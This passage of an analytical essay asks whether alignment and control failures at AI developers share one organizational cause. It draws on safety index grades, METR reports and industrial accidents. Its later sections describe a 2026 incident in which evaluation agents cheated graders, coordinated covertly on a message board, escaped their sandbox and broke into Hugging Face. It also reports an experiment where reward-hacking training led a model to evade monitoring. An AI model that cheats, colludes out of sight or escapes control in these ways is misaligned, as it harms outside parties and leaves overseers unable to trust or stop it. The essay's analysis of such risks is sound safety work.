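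The difference matters for joint failure because difficulty affects careful companies too. If the problem in the two-type model is hard enough to defeat alignment at 40 percent of all developers, however careful, in addition to the failures already in the model, alignment fails at 43 percent of careful developers and 70 percent of neglectful ones. Out of a thousand developers, alignment fails at 484, up from 140, and both safeguards fail at about 87, up from 52. But an alignment failure is now much weaker evidence that control has failed too. Control fails at 18 percent of the developers whose alignment has failed, down from 37 percent, compared with 14 percent of developers in general.

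This calculation assumes that a developer's ignorance about alignment doesn't affect its control measures, which depends on whether the developer knows it is ignorant. A developer that knows its alignment methods are unreliable has a strong reason to invest in control, and will look like a company that compensates for weak alignment. One that wrongly believes it has solved alignment, as in Wentworth's story, will see little point in monitoring for misalignment and will look like a company that neglects both, even though both developers have good intentions.

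Ignorance may also cause some neglect. A reader objected to Wentworth that no technical research can help with greedy or reckless leaders. Wentworth answered that it can, because in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, it is cheaper and easier for leaders to do the safe thing and for regulators to write rules. On that view, better science would make alignment and control more reliable and tempt fewer companies to skip them.

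### What the companies' grades show

The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, before the summer's incidents. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades.

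| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
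| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score, rounded (maximum 4.3) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six of the index's domains, so quality in one domain seems to go with quality in the others. But the index doesn't grade alignment and control separately. Both fall under existential safety, which also covers other things and which six of the nine companies failed.

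Any calculation therefore has to use proxies. The grade for current harms depends partly on how a company's models behave in safety tests, so it is a rough proxy for alignment. The grade for safety frameworks covers published plans for containing and monitoring dangerous models and for deciding who may stop a release, so it is a rough proxy for control. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For these two proxies it is 0.74, with tied companies sharing the average of their places.

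That correlation is high, but nearly all of it comes from the gap between the three leaders and everyone else. Among the other six companies, the correlation is 0.06. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms without having published a safety framework, while xAI has published one and failed on current harms. Even with all nine companies, a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and it assumes the companies are a random sample, which they aren't.

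The graders' general impressions of a company could also inflate the figure. Graders chose their own weights for the evidence within each domain, and one who admires a company's safety plans may judge its incidents more kindly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much this happened.

Disclosure may be a bigger problem, because the reviewers relied mainly on what companies chose to reveal. The ranking for information sharing has a correlation of 0.98 with the one for safety frameworks and 0.82 with the one for current harms. If openness were the only thing linking the two proxies, their expected correlation would be about 0.98 × 0.82, or 0.80, so openness alone could account for the observed 0.74. But a company may be open because it takes safety seriously, in which case openness is a sign of the shared cause rather than an alternative explanation.

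Business models also matter. The three leaders sell closed models, while four of the five lowest-ranked companies release models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to development, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company can't monitor what strangers do with a downloaded copy of its model, but it can still monitor its own agents, so releasing open models only partly excuses a low ranking.

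The proxy for alignment is the weaker of the two. The "Current harms" category also covers watermarks, privacy and military work, and the reviewers gave xAI a failing grade there largely over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. That harm came from a failure to restrict users rather than from any aims of the model's own. One reviewer said alignment had arguably worked "too well" in some of the worst harms so far, because the models flattered their users or did as they were told.

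### Published research and monitoring plans

The evidence collected for the existential-safety grades is more directly relevant to this question. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, keeps a list of companies' technical safety research, and the Future of Life Institute extended that list to May 2026. The institute also recorded what each company had said about monitoring its own use of AI.

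| Company | Safety papers since 2023 | Monitoring and control of internal AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Promises to log all critical AI development and have AI analyze the logs, as part of its plan for automated research |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Will add safeguards, such as monitoring of reasoning, if it judges the risk unacceptable without them |
| OpenAI | 28 | Already monitors its standard internal coding agents |
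| Meta | 9 | Promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | No public plan |
| Z.ai | 0 | No public plan, but described its measures in the institute's survey |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 each | No public plan |

The four companies with the most papers are also the only four that have publicly discussed internal monitoring. This fits the view that both safeguards reflect the same attitude. Among the three leaders, however, OpenAI has the fewest papers but gives the most concrete account of a monitor already running.

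Z.ai is the best example of what Shlegeris had in mind. The Chinese company has published no technical safety research that met the list's criteria, yet it told the institute that it logs all staff inputs to its models and the models' outputs, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and searches them for abnormal activity. These are the easy, unobtrusive measures that a company could adopt without much alignment research. Z.ai also reported live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs, which is more intrusive. The institute could not verify any of these claims.

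Alibaba Cloud looks like the opposite case, with a few papers and no public plan for monitoring. But Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Z.ai would look just like them if it had not answered either, so some of the four may do more monitoring than is publicly known. The count of papers also favors large companies and includes research on misuse and on overseeing models as well as on alignment proper, so it probably exaggerates how closely alignment and control go together.

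Changes over time are a better place to look for trade-offs, and the institute's records contain two suggestive cases. Under an earlier version of Meta's safety framework, the company had to stop development when a model reached the critical risk threshold. Under the April 2026 version, it is to develop with mitigations instead. At the next threshold down, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The update also added loss of control to the risks the framework covers.

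In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment if it couldn't meet its safety requirements in time. In the second it said it might, and in the third it dropped the commitment. The April 2026 version then strengthened the parts about misalignment and internal use. Both companies thus added plans for handling a dangerous model while weakening their promises not to build or release one. Kulveit would expect this pattern, but the plans can include alignment training as well as control, and competition alone would have been enough reason to weaken the promises.

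### METR's view from inside four companies

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether the companies' agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

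According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behavior but were "of variable quality".

METR did not present the misbehavior as one company's failing. The ignorance Wentworth describes is a likely explanation, because even companies with dozens of published safety papers have not eliminated the misbehavior. The most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so all four companies had something readable to monitor, but METR found that some monitored it better than others. The quality of monitoring therefore seems to depend more on the individual company than the misbehavior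 does. If so, a developer's monitoring may be better evidence of its attitude to safety than its models' behavior is.

Outsiders can't tell whether the company with the weakest monitor also had the worst-behaved agents, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It let them redact private information and gave them the option of leaving the project without any announcement. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

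All four companies volunteered, and they are the top four in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. The companies most likely to neglect both safeguards are among the other five, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of them.

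## What do accidents in other industries show about neglect that disables several safeguards?

Outsiders know little about how AI developers neglect their safeguards, but older industries have long records of accidents and inspections. Accident investigations can show how one organizational cause disables several safeguards. Inspection records give a better idea of how often that happens.

### Bhopal, 1984

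In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide owned just over half the shares. On the night of December 2, about a tonne of water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of MIC. The mixture heated up until the pressure opened a safety valve, and gas escaped over the city for about two hours. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024) gives the Indian government's count of 15,248 deaths and 554,895 injuries.

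The plant was losing money, and its owners planned to close it by the end of the year. They stopped making MIC in October but kept the remaining stock to turn into pesticide. Several safeguards had already stopped working by then, as a timetable in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) shows. In June, the staff had shut down the refrigeration that kept the MIC at about 0°C, and its temperature rose to between 15 and 20°C. The tank's temperature alarm was set to go off at 11°C, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*, a series on process safety. That was now below the tank's usual temperature, so the alarm was no longer a useful warning. The staff disconnected it and never reset it to a higher temperature. Shutting down the refrigeration removed a way to slow a runaway reaction, and it also led to the loss of the alarm, which was the best way to notice one.

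| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip blinds (metal plates inside pipes) | Keep washing water away from the MIC | Nobody had fitted them | Fewer maintenance staff |
| Refrigeration | Slow any reaction | Off since June | Cost-cutting, perhaps also leaking pumps |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Useless since June | No refrigeration |
| Pressure gauge | Warn of a reaction | Working, but with no alarm for high pressure | Design |
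| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby; staff tried to restart it | Managers underestimated the danger after production stopped |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected | Staff had removed a corroded pipe and not replaced it |
| Water curtain | Contain gas outside the tank | Unable to reach the vent | Design, perhaps also low water pressure |
| Public alarm | Warn the neighbors | Sounded, then silenced | Unclear |

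The night shift could have caught the problem from the pressure gauge. The pressure rose from 1.1 to 1.7 bar between 10:20 and 11 p.m., but the shift changed in between, and the new operator saw a reading within the normal range. Just over an hour later, the needle was at the top of the scale.

Saving money does explain much of this. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes a series of savings that ended with a 1983 program of deep cuts to staffing, maintenance and training. According to a diagram it reproduces from a campaign website, the plant shut down refrigeration to cut costs and shipped the refrigerant elsewhere. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a campaigners' account, quotes Union Carbide's own investigators as concluding that a colder tank would have given the staff considerably more time to act. But the cooling system pumped MIC through heat exchangers, and the plant's MIC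 pumps leaked. In 1982, a failed pump seal had put sixteen employees in hospital. The plant may therefore have shut the system down for safety as well as to save money.

Neglect doesn't explain every failure in the table. The plant's designers intended the water curtain for spills on the ground, but the gas escaped about 30 meters up. The scrubber would probably have been too small for a release this size even in good repair, and nobody knows whether the flare could have handled it. Counting eight failed safeguards therefore exaggerates how much protection the cuts removed.

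The Indian government and Union Carbide each investigated. They agreed that the refrigeration, alarms, flare and scrubber were out of action, but not on how the water got in. The government's scientists blamed the washing of nearby pipes, while Union Carbide blamed sabotage, which could explain the water but not why the plant had gone five months without refrigeration. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reported in March 1985 that Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, was already hinting at a deliberate act and said the parent company had not known of the plant's problems. Yet *Bhopal Lives* reports that a team from the company's headquarters had found 61 safety and maintenance problems there in May 1982, 30 of them major.

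### How two savings brought water to the tank

*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces the water to decisions made years earlier. Union Carbide's design standard called for stainless steel wherever MIC might flow, because rust turns MIC into a solid that clogs pipes. To save money, the plant's engineers used carbon steel for the vent pipes. This seemed safe because a constant flow of nitrogen, there to prevent fires, also kept out the damp air that causes rust.

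Then the pumps that moved MIC out of the tank proved unreliable, so the staff began pushing it out with nitrogen instead. This meant closing the vent valve and interrupting the flow that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted, solid deposits built up, and the valves no longer closed properly. Workers began routinely washing the deposits out with water. Bloch thinks that on the night of the accident, they were washing the valve directly above the tank and relied on a second valve to keep the water out. The second valve was made of the same steel and probably leaked for the same reason.

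Each step solved an immediate problem, and nobody had to decide to make the plant unsafe. But together the changes brought water close to MIC, which must never touch it, and weakened the valves that kept them apart. Bloch and Vaughen call this a new common-cause failure. The parent company, Union Carbide, ran the same process more carefully at its sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, which used stainless steel throughout and never let its MIC get warmer than 5°C.

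### Davis-Besse, 2002

Production pressure can also stop people from acting on safeguards that still work. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel liner about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant.

That September, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lessons-learned task force reported failures of both prevention and detection. Staff had left boric acid on the lid for years. Managers had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings around the lid, which would have made it easier to clean and inspect. Meanwhile, rust-colored particles were clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. By late 2001, staff were changing the filters every other day but did not trace the particles to the lid.

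In its own analysis, the operating company blamed its focus on production, combined with doing the minimum that regulators required. The regulator also contributed by agreeing to let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002, although it had wanted plants at risk of this kind of leak to inspect their lids by the end of 2001.

### How does one cause reach several safeguards?

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes of people at the controls, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers and managers create long before an accident. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. One latent condition can open holes in several slices. At Bhopal, the staffing cuts left the night shift without a maintenance crew to fit slip blinds, and they also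 put operators without full MIC training in charge of the tanks.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a reason safeguards weaken over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described work as bounded by three limits: the organization must not go broke, staff can handle only so much work, and operations must stay safe. Managers steer away from the first limit and staff from the second, so the work drifts toward the third. Having several safeguards makes that drift harder to notice. If a crew skips one, usually nothing happens because the others still work. The crew concludes that the shortcut is harmless, while another crew may be concluding the same about a different safeguard. Rasmussen counted Bhopal among the accidents that fit this pattern.

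On this account, a company could lose two safeguards at once even if none of its executives dismissed safety. An alignment team could shorten its evaluations and a monitoring team could let its coverage decline, each assuming the other still provided a backup.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near-accidents with US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), went further and argued that an added safeguard can make things worse. The safeguard can introduce a new fault. In 1966, a metal plate added for safety at the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. People may also become less careful because they expect someone else to catch their errors, or the organization may use the extra margin to run faster. Jan Kulveit's worry that control would make companies comfortable with poorly aligned agents is an example of this last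 problem. The nitrogen at Bhopal is another, in a way, since engineers decided that cheaper steel would do because the nitrogen protected the pipes.

### Why famous accidents prove less than they seem to

Investigators study Bhopal because it was a catastrophe, and it became one because nearly everything failed. In the earlier example of a thousand companies, both safeguards failed at ten if the failures were independent and at a hundred if they always coincided. In either case, investigators who visited only those companies would find two broken safeguards at each one, so they couldn't tell a strong shared cause from bad luck. To tell the difference, they would also have to visit the companies where at least one safeguard held.

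Hindsight also weakens the evidence, because an investigator who looks for budget cuts or postponed repairs after a disaster will usually find some, but would also find some at most plants that never have a disaster. Davis-Besse is slightly better evidence because the liner held, averting a disaster, although the case is famous only because so much else went wrong.

The cases are more useful for showing how several safeguards fail together. At Bhopal, the temperature alarm didn't work as a direct result of the loss of refrigeration, and we can see this without comparing Bhopal with other plants.

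### Do plants that break one rule also break others?

Gray and Shadbegian studied 116 US pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990, including mills where nothing had gone wrong, in *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (2004). They asked whether mills that broke water pollution or workplace safety rules were also more likely to break air pollution rules. They used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and accounted for each mill's size, age, technology and owner. Mills complied with the air rules all year in 76 percent of the yearly records.

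| Other measure | Simple correlation with air compliance | Difference in air compliance between the best and worst records |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution violations | −0.08 | 11 percentage points |
| Workplace safety violations | −0.12 | 14 percentage points |
| Toxic releases | −0.09 | No significant effect |

Paper mills that broke the water rules more often were also modestly more likely to break the air rules. With the other factors at their averages, a mill that never broke the water rules would break the air rules in roughly 22 percent of years. A mill that broke the water rules every year would break the air rules in roughly 33 percent, about 1.5 times as often. In the earlier model with careful and neglectful developers, control failed at 37 percent of the developers whose alignment had failed and at 10 percent of the rest, a ratio of about 3.6. If AI developers resemble paper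 mills, that model greatly exaggerates how closely alignment and control failures go together.

The mill figures could understate or overstate the link. Gray and Shadbegian counted a mill as having no workplace violations in any year without an inspection, which would hide some bad records and weaken the link. But a mill with one known problem may attract more inspectors, who then find others. The water records also covered only the later years, so each mill has a single water figure for the whole period, and the 1,160 yearly observations contain much less information about water than 1,160 separate measurements would.

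Neither the size nor the profitability of the company that owned a mill had a significant effect on compliance, so the results don't support the idea that financially weak companies neglect everything. Gray and Shadbegian do mention an earlier study by Eric Helland in which more profitable firms had fewer violations. Research on steel mills by Gray and Mary Deily found that plants under the same owner tended to have similar compliance records, so company characteristics other than size and profit may affect compliance.

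Later work weakly supports the same pattern. A preliminary summary on the website of the EPA, the US environmental regulator, reports that in 1990s data, plants with water violations were again less likely to follow the air rules. *Assessing Multi-Dimensional Performances* (Shadbegian and Gray, 2005) used actual emissions from 327 paper mills, 121 oil refineries and 83 steel mills between 1990 and 2000 to test whether plants that emitted more of one pollutant than expected also emitted more of another. The relationship was positive in 14 of 24 comparisons between different types of pollution, such as air and water, when chance alone would give 12 on average.

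The result may be weak partly because safeguards can work against each other. Shadbegian and Gray note that filtering particles out of smoke can leave toxic sludge, so reducing one kind of pollution may increase another. Emissions also depend on a plant's equipment, which can make poor management hard to distinguish from an old boiler in the data.

### Organizations that kept their safeguards working

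Some organizations keep their safeguards working under production pressure. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. A carrier's crew has to launch and land planes quickly on a crowded deck. Several people watch each landing from different positions, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop it. Crews train constantly, and officers praise people who report their own mistakes. These practices keep one person who is rushing from disabling every check at once.

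Sagan objected that this research relied too heavily on organizations with good records. In military archives, he found many close calls despite an apparently excellent record. Selecting successes for study creates the same problem as selecting disasters, because less reliable organizations may have had similar habits. Navies also differ from companies in that they don't lose customers when they cancel a landing.

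Macleod was working at a fertilizer factory in Scotland when the Bhopal disaster happened. The factory's owner, the British chemical company ICI, played the staff a recorded speech in which its head, John Harvey-Jones, said that if ICI couldn't afford to run a process safely, it shouldn't run it at all. The factory was losing money to competitors in eastern Europe. By Macleod's account, ICI kept up training and maintenance and closed the factory's plants one by one, until none were left in the early 1990s. This is one employee's recollection, but it describes a company that responded to the kind of financial pressure Bhopal faced by ending production at the site rather than neglecting its safeguards.

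Safety and output don't always compete so directly. In 36 of 45 comparisons, Shadbegian and Gray found that plants with higher productivity than expected had lower emissions than expected. They suggest that good managers may both raise productivity and reduce emissions. If that holds for AI developers, the best-run companies could implement control more easily than their rivals, and neglecting control may not make a company much faster.

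### Which lessons carry over to AI developers?

Macleod blames the decline of the Bhopal plant on cost-cutting, Bloch and Vaughen emphasize workarounds, and the 1985 Loss Prevention Bulletin blames the gradual decay of safeguards that were once well designed. All three could happen at an AI developer, where the alignment and monitoring teams depend on the same budget, engineers under deadline invent workarounds, and a monitor can lose coverage without anyone noticing. False alarms also tempt developers to turn off alerts, much as staff at Bhopal disconnected an alarm that had become meaningless. OpenAI switched off alerts for its internal coding agents, but this is a milder case because the company still reviews that activity.

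Frontier AI developers face a different financial pressure than Bhopal did. Bhopal's safeguards decayed at a shrinking plant that was about to close, whereas frontier developers are growing, can raise billions of dollars, and are short of time more than money. Davis-Besse is the closer parallel, because its managers kept a working plant running and put off the inspection.

Union Carbide also had written standards for its pipes and tank temperatures, so an inspector could identify exactly what the Bhopal plant had done wrong. AI developers have no settled standard for how much of an agent's activity a monitor should cover or how quickly someone should answer an alert. That makes neglect harder to prove and perhaps more likely. Developers also lack the chemical industry's decades of failure data, and a misaligned agent, unlike a chemical, might look for gaps in its monitoring.

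Paper mills that violated air, water or workplace safety rules tended to violate the others too. These were fixed rules enforced by inspectors. Violations were not clearly linked to toxic releases, for which the government mainly required mills to publish their figures. Gray and Shadbegian suggest that some mills have a "culture of compliance" that applies to regulation in general but has less effect where there is no rule to obey. Most alignment and control work is still voluntary, so the result for toxic releases may be more relevant to AI developers.

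## Did one organizational cause lie behind the AI incidents of 2026?

The most thoroughly documented AI incident of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet. From July 11 to 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, looking for ways to get a passing score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

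Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behavior for METR and Redwood Research, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents during training. Nearly everything public about the organizational causes therefore comes from OpenAI, mainly from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI admits a good deal in both, but a company can more easily admit to a coordination mistake between teams than to a habit of cutting corners.

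### What failed, and in what order

Alignment failed first. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained and copied the original, and earned a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized messages between agents had also become more common.

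The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. During its investigation, OpenAI looked into whether they were, after the agents had spent days trying to pass them.

Control failed because OpenAI ran the evaluations without any of the safeguards it already uses for customers' agents: instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers that screen for dangerous hacking requests, and a second model that can review risky actions before they happen. In later tests, the software and instructions that customers receive reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

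OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate what the monitors of early July could have done, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior. Still, the problem was coverage rather than monitorability. OpenAI reports that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's automated grader.

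The response failed over about seven weeks:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service, and rebuilt it with tighter access |
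| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them to the break-in |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach. The agents then had access to the shared service for another week, until their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI might have acted even later if the service had kept working.

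IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both emphasize the failure in incident response. A better response would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would not have prevented the cheating in training, which had already happened, or ensured that the evaluations were monitored from the start.

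### The case for general neglect

Some people close to the industry see OpenAI as a neglectful developer. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough." He argued that rules and laws would not be enough without a change in culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees and thinks OpenAI's cultural problems run deeper than Anthropic's.

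Robinson's view deserves weight because he worked at OpenAI on the documents in which it assesses its own models. But he describes an attitude, and even if he is right about it, the gap in monitoring could have had another cause.

The events of June and July are more specific evidence. By July 5, responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, and two days later OpenAI was running the same kind of test on the same research systems, still without reasoning monitors. It's hard to argue that the risk was still unknown. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run. Such rules use no computing power and slow nobody down until something goes wrong, so expense is a poor excuse for not having had them. OpenAI had an incident response plan for AI safety, but it has had to add a procedure for misaligned behavior.

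The extensive controls OpenAI already had elsewhere are evidence against general neglect. Before the incident, it monitored a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use and many of its frontier training runs. Within about two days of the July 5 discovery, it also rebuilt the service, withdrew shared credentials and told the supplier about a flaw.

The July evaluations ran with the safeguards off, but some critics of the incident have claimed that AI companies run their models this way internally, which is misleading about internal use in general. The claim also conflates safeguards that serve different purposes. A capability test must run without some safeguards. If a classifier blocks a model's hacking attempts, the test measures the classifier instead of the model, and the developer may release the model thinking it is less dangerous than it is. OpenAI also gave some agents far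 more room to reason than its products allow, to find the upper limit of their abilities.

That justifies switching off the classifiers and perhaps the usual instructions, but not leaving out the monitor, which can read an agent's reasoning without changing its score. A test with the classifiers off arguably needs more monitoring than ordinary work, since it has fewer other protections.

### A mistaken choice of coverage

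The missing monitor could instead have resulted from a reasonable decision that turned out badly. OpenAI monitored most of the work of its internal coding agents, which handle real code and data, whereas an agent taking a test runs in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. Someone with limited computing power for monitoring could sensibly have used it on the coding agents first.

This reasoning is weak because it treats the sandbox as a reason not to have a monitor, when a monitor is most useful if the sandbox fails. Without one, OpenAI relied almost entirely on isolation to control the ExploitGym agents, which it had asked to look for security flaws. The company's technical report now calls for several independent controls for each security goal.

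Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident shows that anyone weighed this up, though. The company writes that its monitoring had "historically" focused on coding use rather than on research workloads. That sounds more like a project that started with coding and hadn't yet spread than like a decision. If nobody was responsible for checking which activities still lacked a monitor, calling the gap a "mistaken choice" gives the company too much credit.

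This explanation also works only up to a certain date. A choice that was sensible in April was much less sensible after an OpenAI team saw an agent on the open internet in late May. After July 5 it made no sense, unless the people who could have changed it had not heard what had happened.

### Warnings that did not reach the people in charge

OpenAI says that when the service went down in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. They saw a compromised piece of software, repaired it, and thought the problem was solved. Resuming the evaluations on July 7 seemed to them the natural next step.

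The OpenAI team that noticed the agent in late May, six weeks earlier, saw the message board and the internet access, the two things that would matter most in July. OpenAI has not said who was on that team, whether they reported what they saw, or what happened to any report. Part of the trouble may be that the behavior fit no established category. Agents passing notes to each other about a test partly resemble both the intruders that security engineers look for and the models with the wrong aims that alignment researchers look for.

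Poor communication doesn't explain June 27, though. The responders themselves connected the alert to a message board and to agents using the shared service to move through the network. They knew enough to be worried, but the advice was still to let the run continue. They may have thought odd behavior was normal in a hacking test. If so, the failure was one of judgment, and passing the message on faster would have helped only if whoever received it had judged differently.

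| Failure | General neglect | Mistaken coverage | Poor communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | Possible | Partly, since some runs had no monitor | Unlikely |
| No reasoning monitor on the evaluations | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| Advice on June 27 to continue | Possible | Unlikely | Partly |
| Restart on July 7 | Possible | Partly | Likely |

General neglect could explain every row, but this is weak evidence for it because neglect could explain almost any accident at any company. The same problem of hindsight affects the Bhopal investigations. The other two explanations each explain only part of what happened, but specific facts in OpenAI's account support them, such as where its monitors were running and what its leaders did not know.

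They are also compatible with a milder kind of neglect. A company in a hurry is likely to leave its monitoring unfinished and its teams poorly connected, even if its managers take misalignment seriously. James Reason would have called these latent conditions. OpenAI has not published how it set its deadlines or staffed its response teams, so it is unclear whether haste produced these conditions there.

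### Did OpenAI leave out the monitor to save money?

No public source shows that one organizational cause lay behind the incidents. OpenAI's two accounts don't attribute the gap in monitoring to cost, and none of the press coverage cites a rejected budget request or an employee who describes one. But according to its headline, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists what the company still hasn't disclosed, and security experts at IANS found that broader questions about controls and governance remained open. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak support for OpenAI.

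OpenAI's choices about isolation come closest to showing a cost motive. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its network controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time. Some tasks needed software packages or web pages, so the company gave agents limited ways to get them, including the shared service that the agents later took over. Lost usefulness is part of the control tax. OpenAI accepted a somewhat weaker sandbox in return for more capable agents, as nearly every developer does to some extent, and the agents exploited that weakness.

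There is only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI limited monitoring to save money. After the incident, it began to invest "significantly more" computing power in monitoring, so wider coverage was a real expense, and one the company could afford once it decided to. This is equally consistent with the company not having seen the need earlier.

### A failure that passed through the training

Alignment and control at OpenAI were also connected in a way that did not depend on a common manager. The research model that drove the attack was partly trained while the first message board existed and agents could reach the internet through the shared service, neither of which OpenAI had intended. Weak isolation in May and June gave the agents opportunities to cheat, training reinforced some of the cheating, and the resulting model was better prepared to get around the isolation in July.

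This is a chain of failures, each causing the next, rather than a single cause affecting both safeguards. The lack of a monitor helped the chain continue, because nobody saw how fast the cheating was spreading until OpenAI searched the old records.

Anthropic has deliberately tested part of the same chain. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the company trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, tamper with its own rewards and avoid safety monitoring. Before this training, the same model did not show comparable behavior. Training only on flawed tasks is much harsher than normal training, so the experiment shows that cheating can develop into attacks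 on control but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Joint failure is weaker evidence of neglect when a misaligned agent can itself defeat control. In the earlier model with two types of developer, both safeguards failed at 52 developers, of which 50, or 96 percent, were neglectful. If the agent defeats control in half of all alignment failures at both types of developer, and control fails at the developer's usual rate in the other half, both safeguards would fail at 75 neglectful developers and 21 careful ones. The neglectful share would then drop to 78 percent. If careful developers are also four times as likely as neglectful ones to monitor most of their coding agents, the neglectful share would be 47 percent among the developers that did so and still had both safeguards fail.

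These numbers are invented, as were those in the original model, and giving more weight to the events of June 27 would raise the figure again. But they show how easily evidence other than the double failure can change the conclusion.

### Anthropic found its incidents months late

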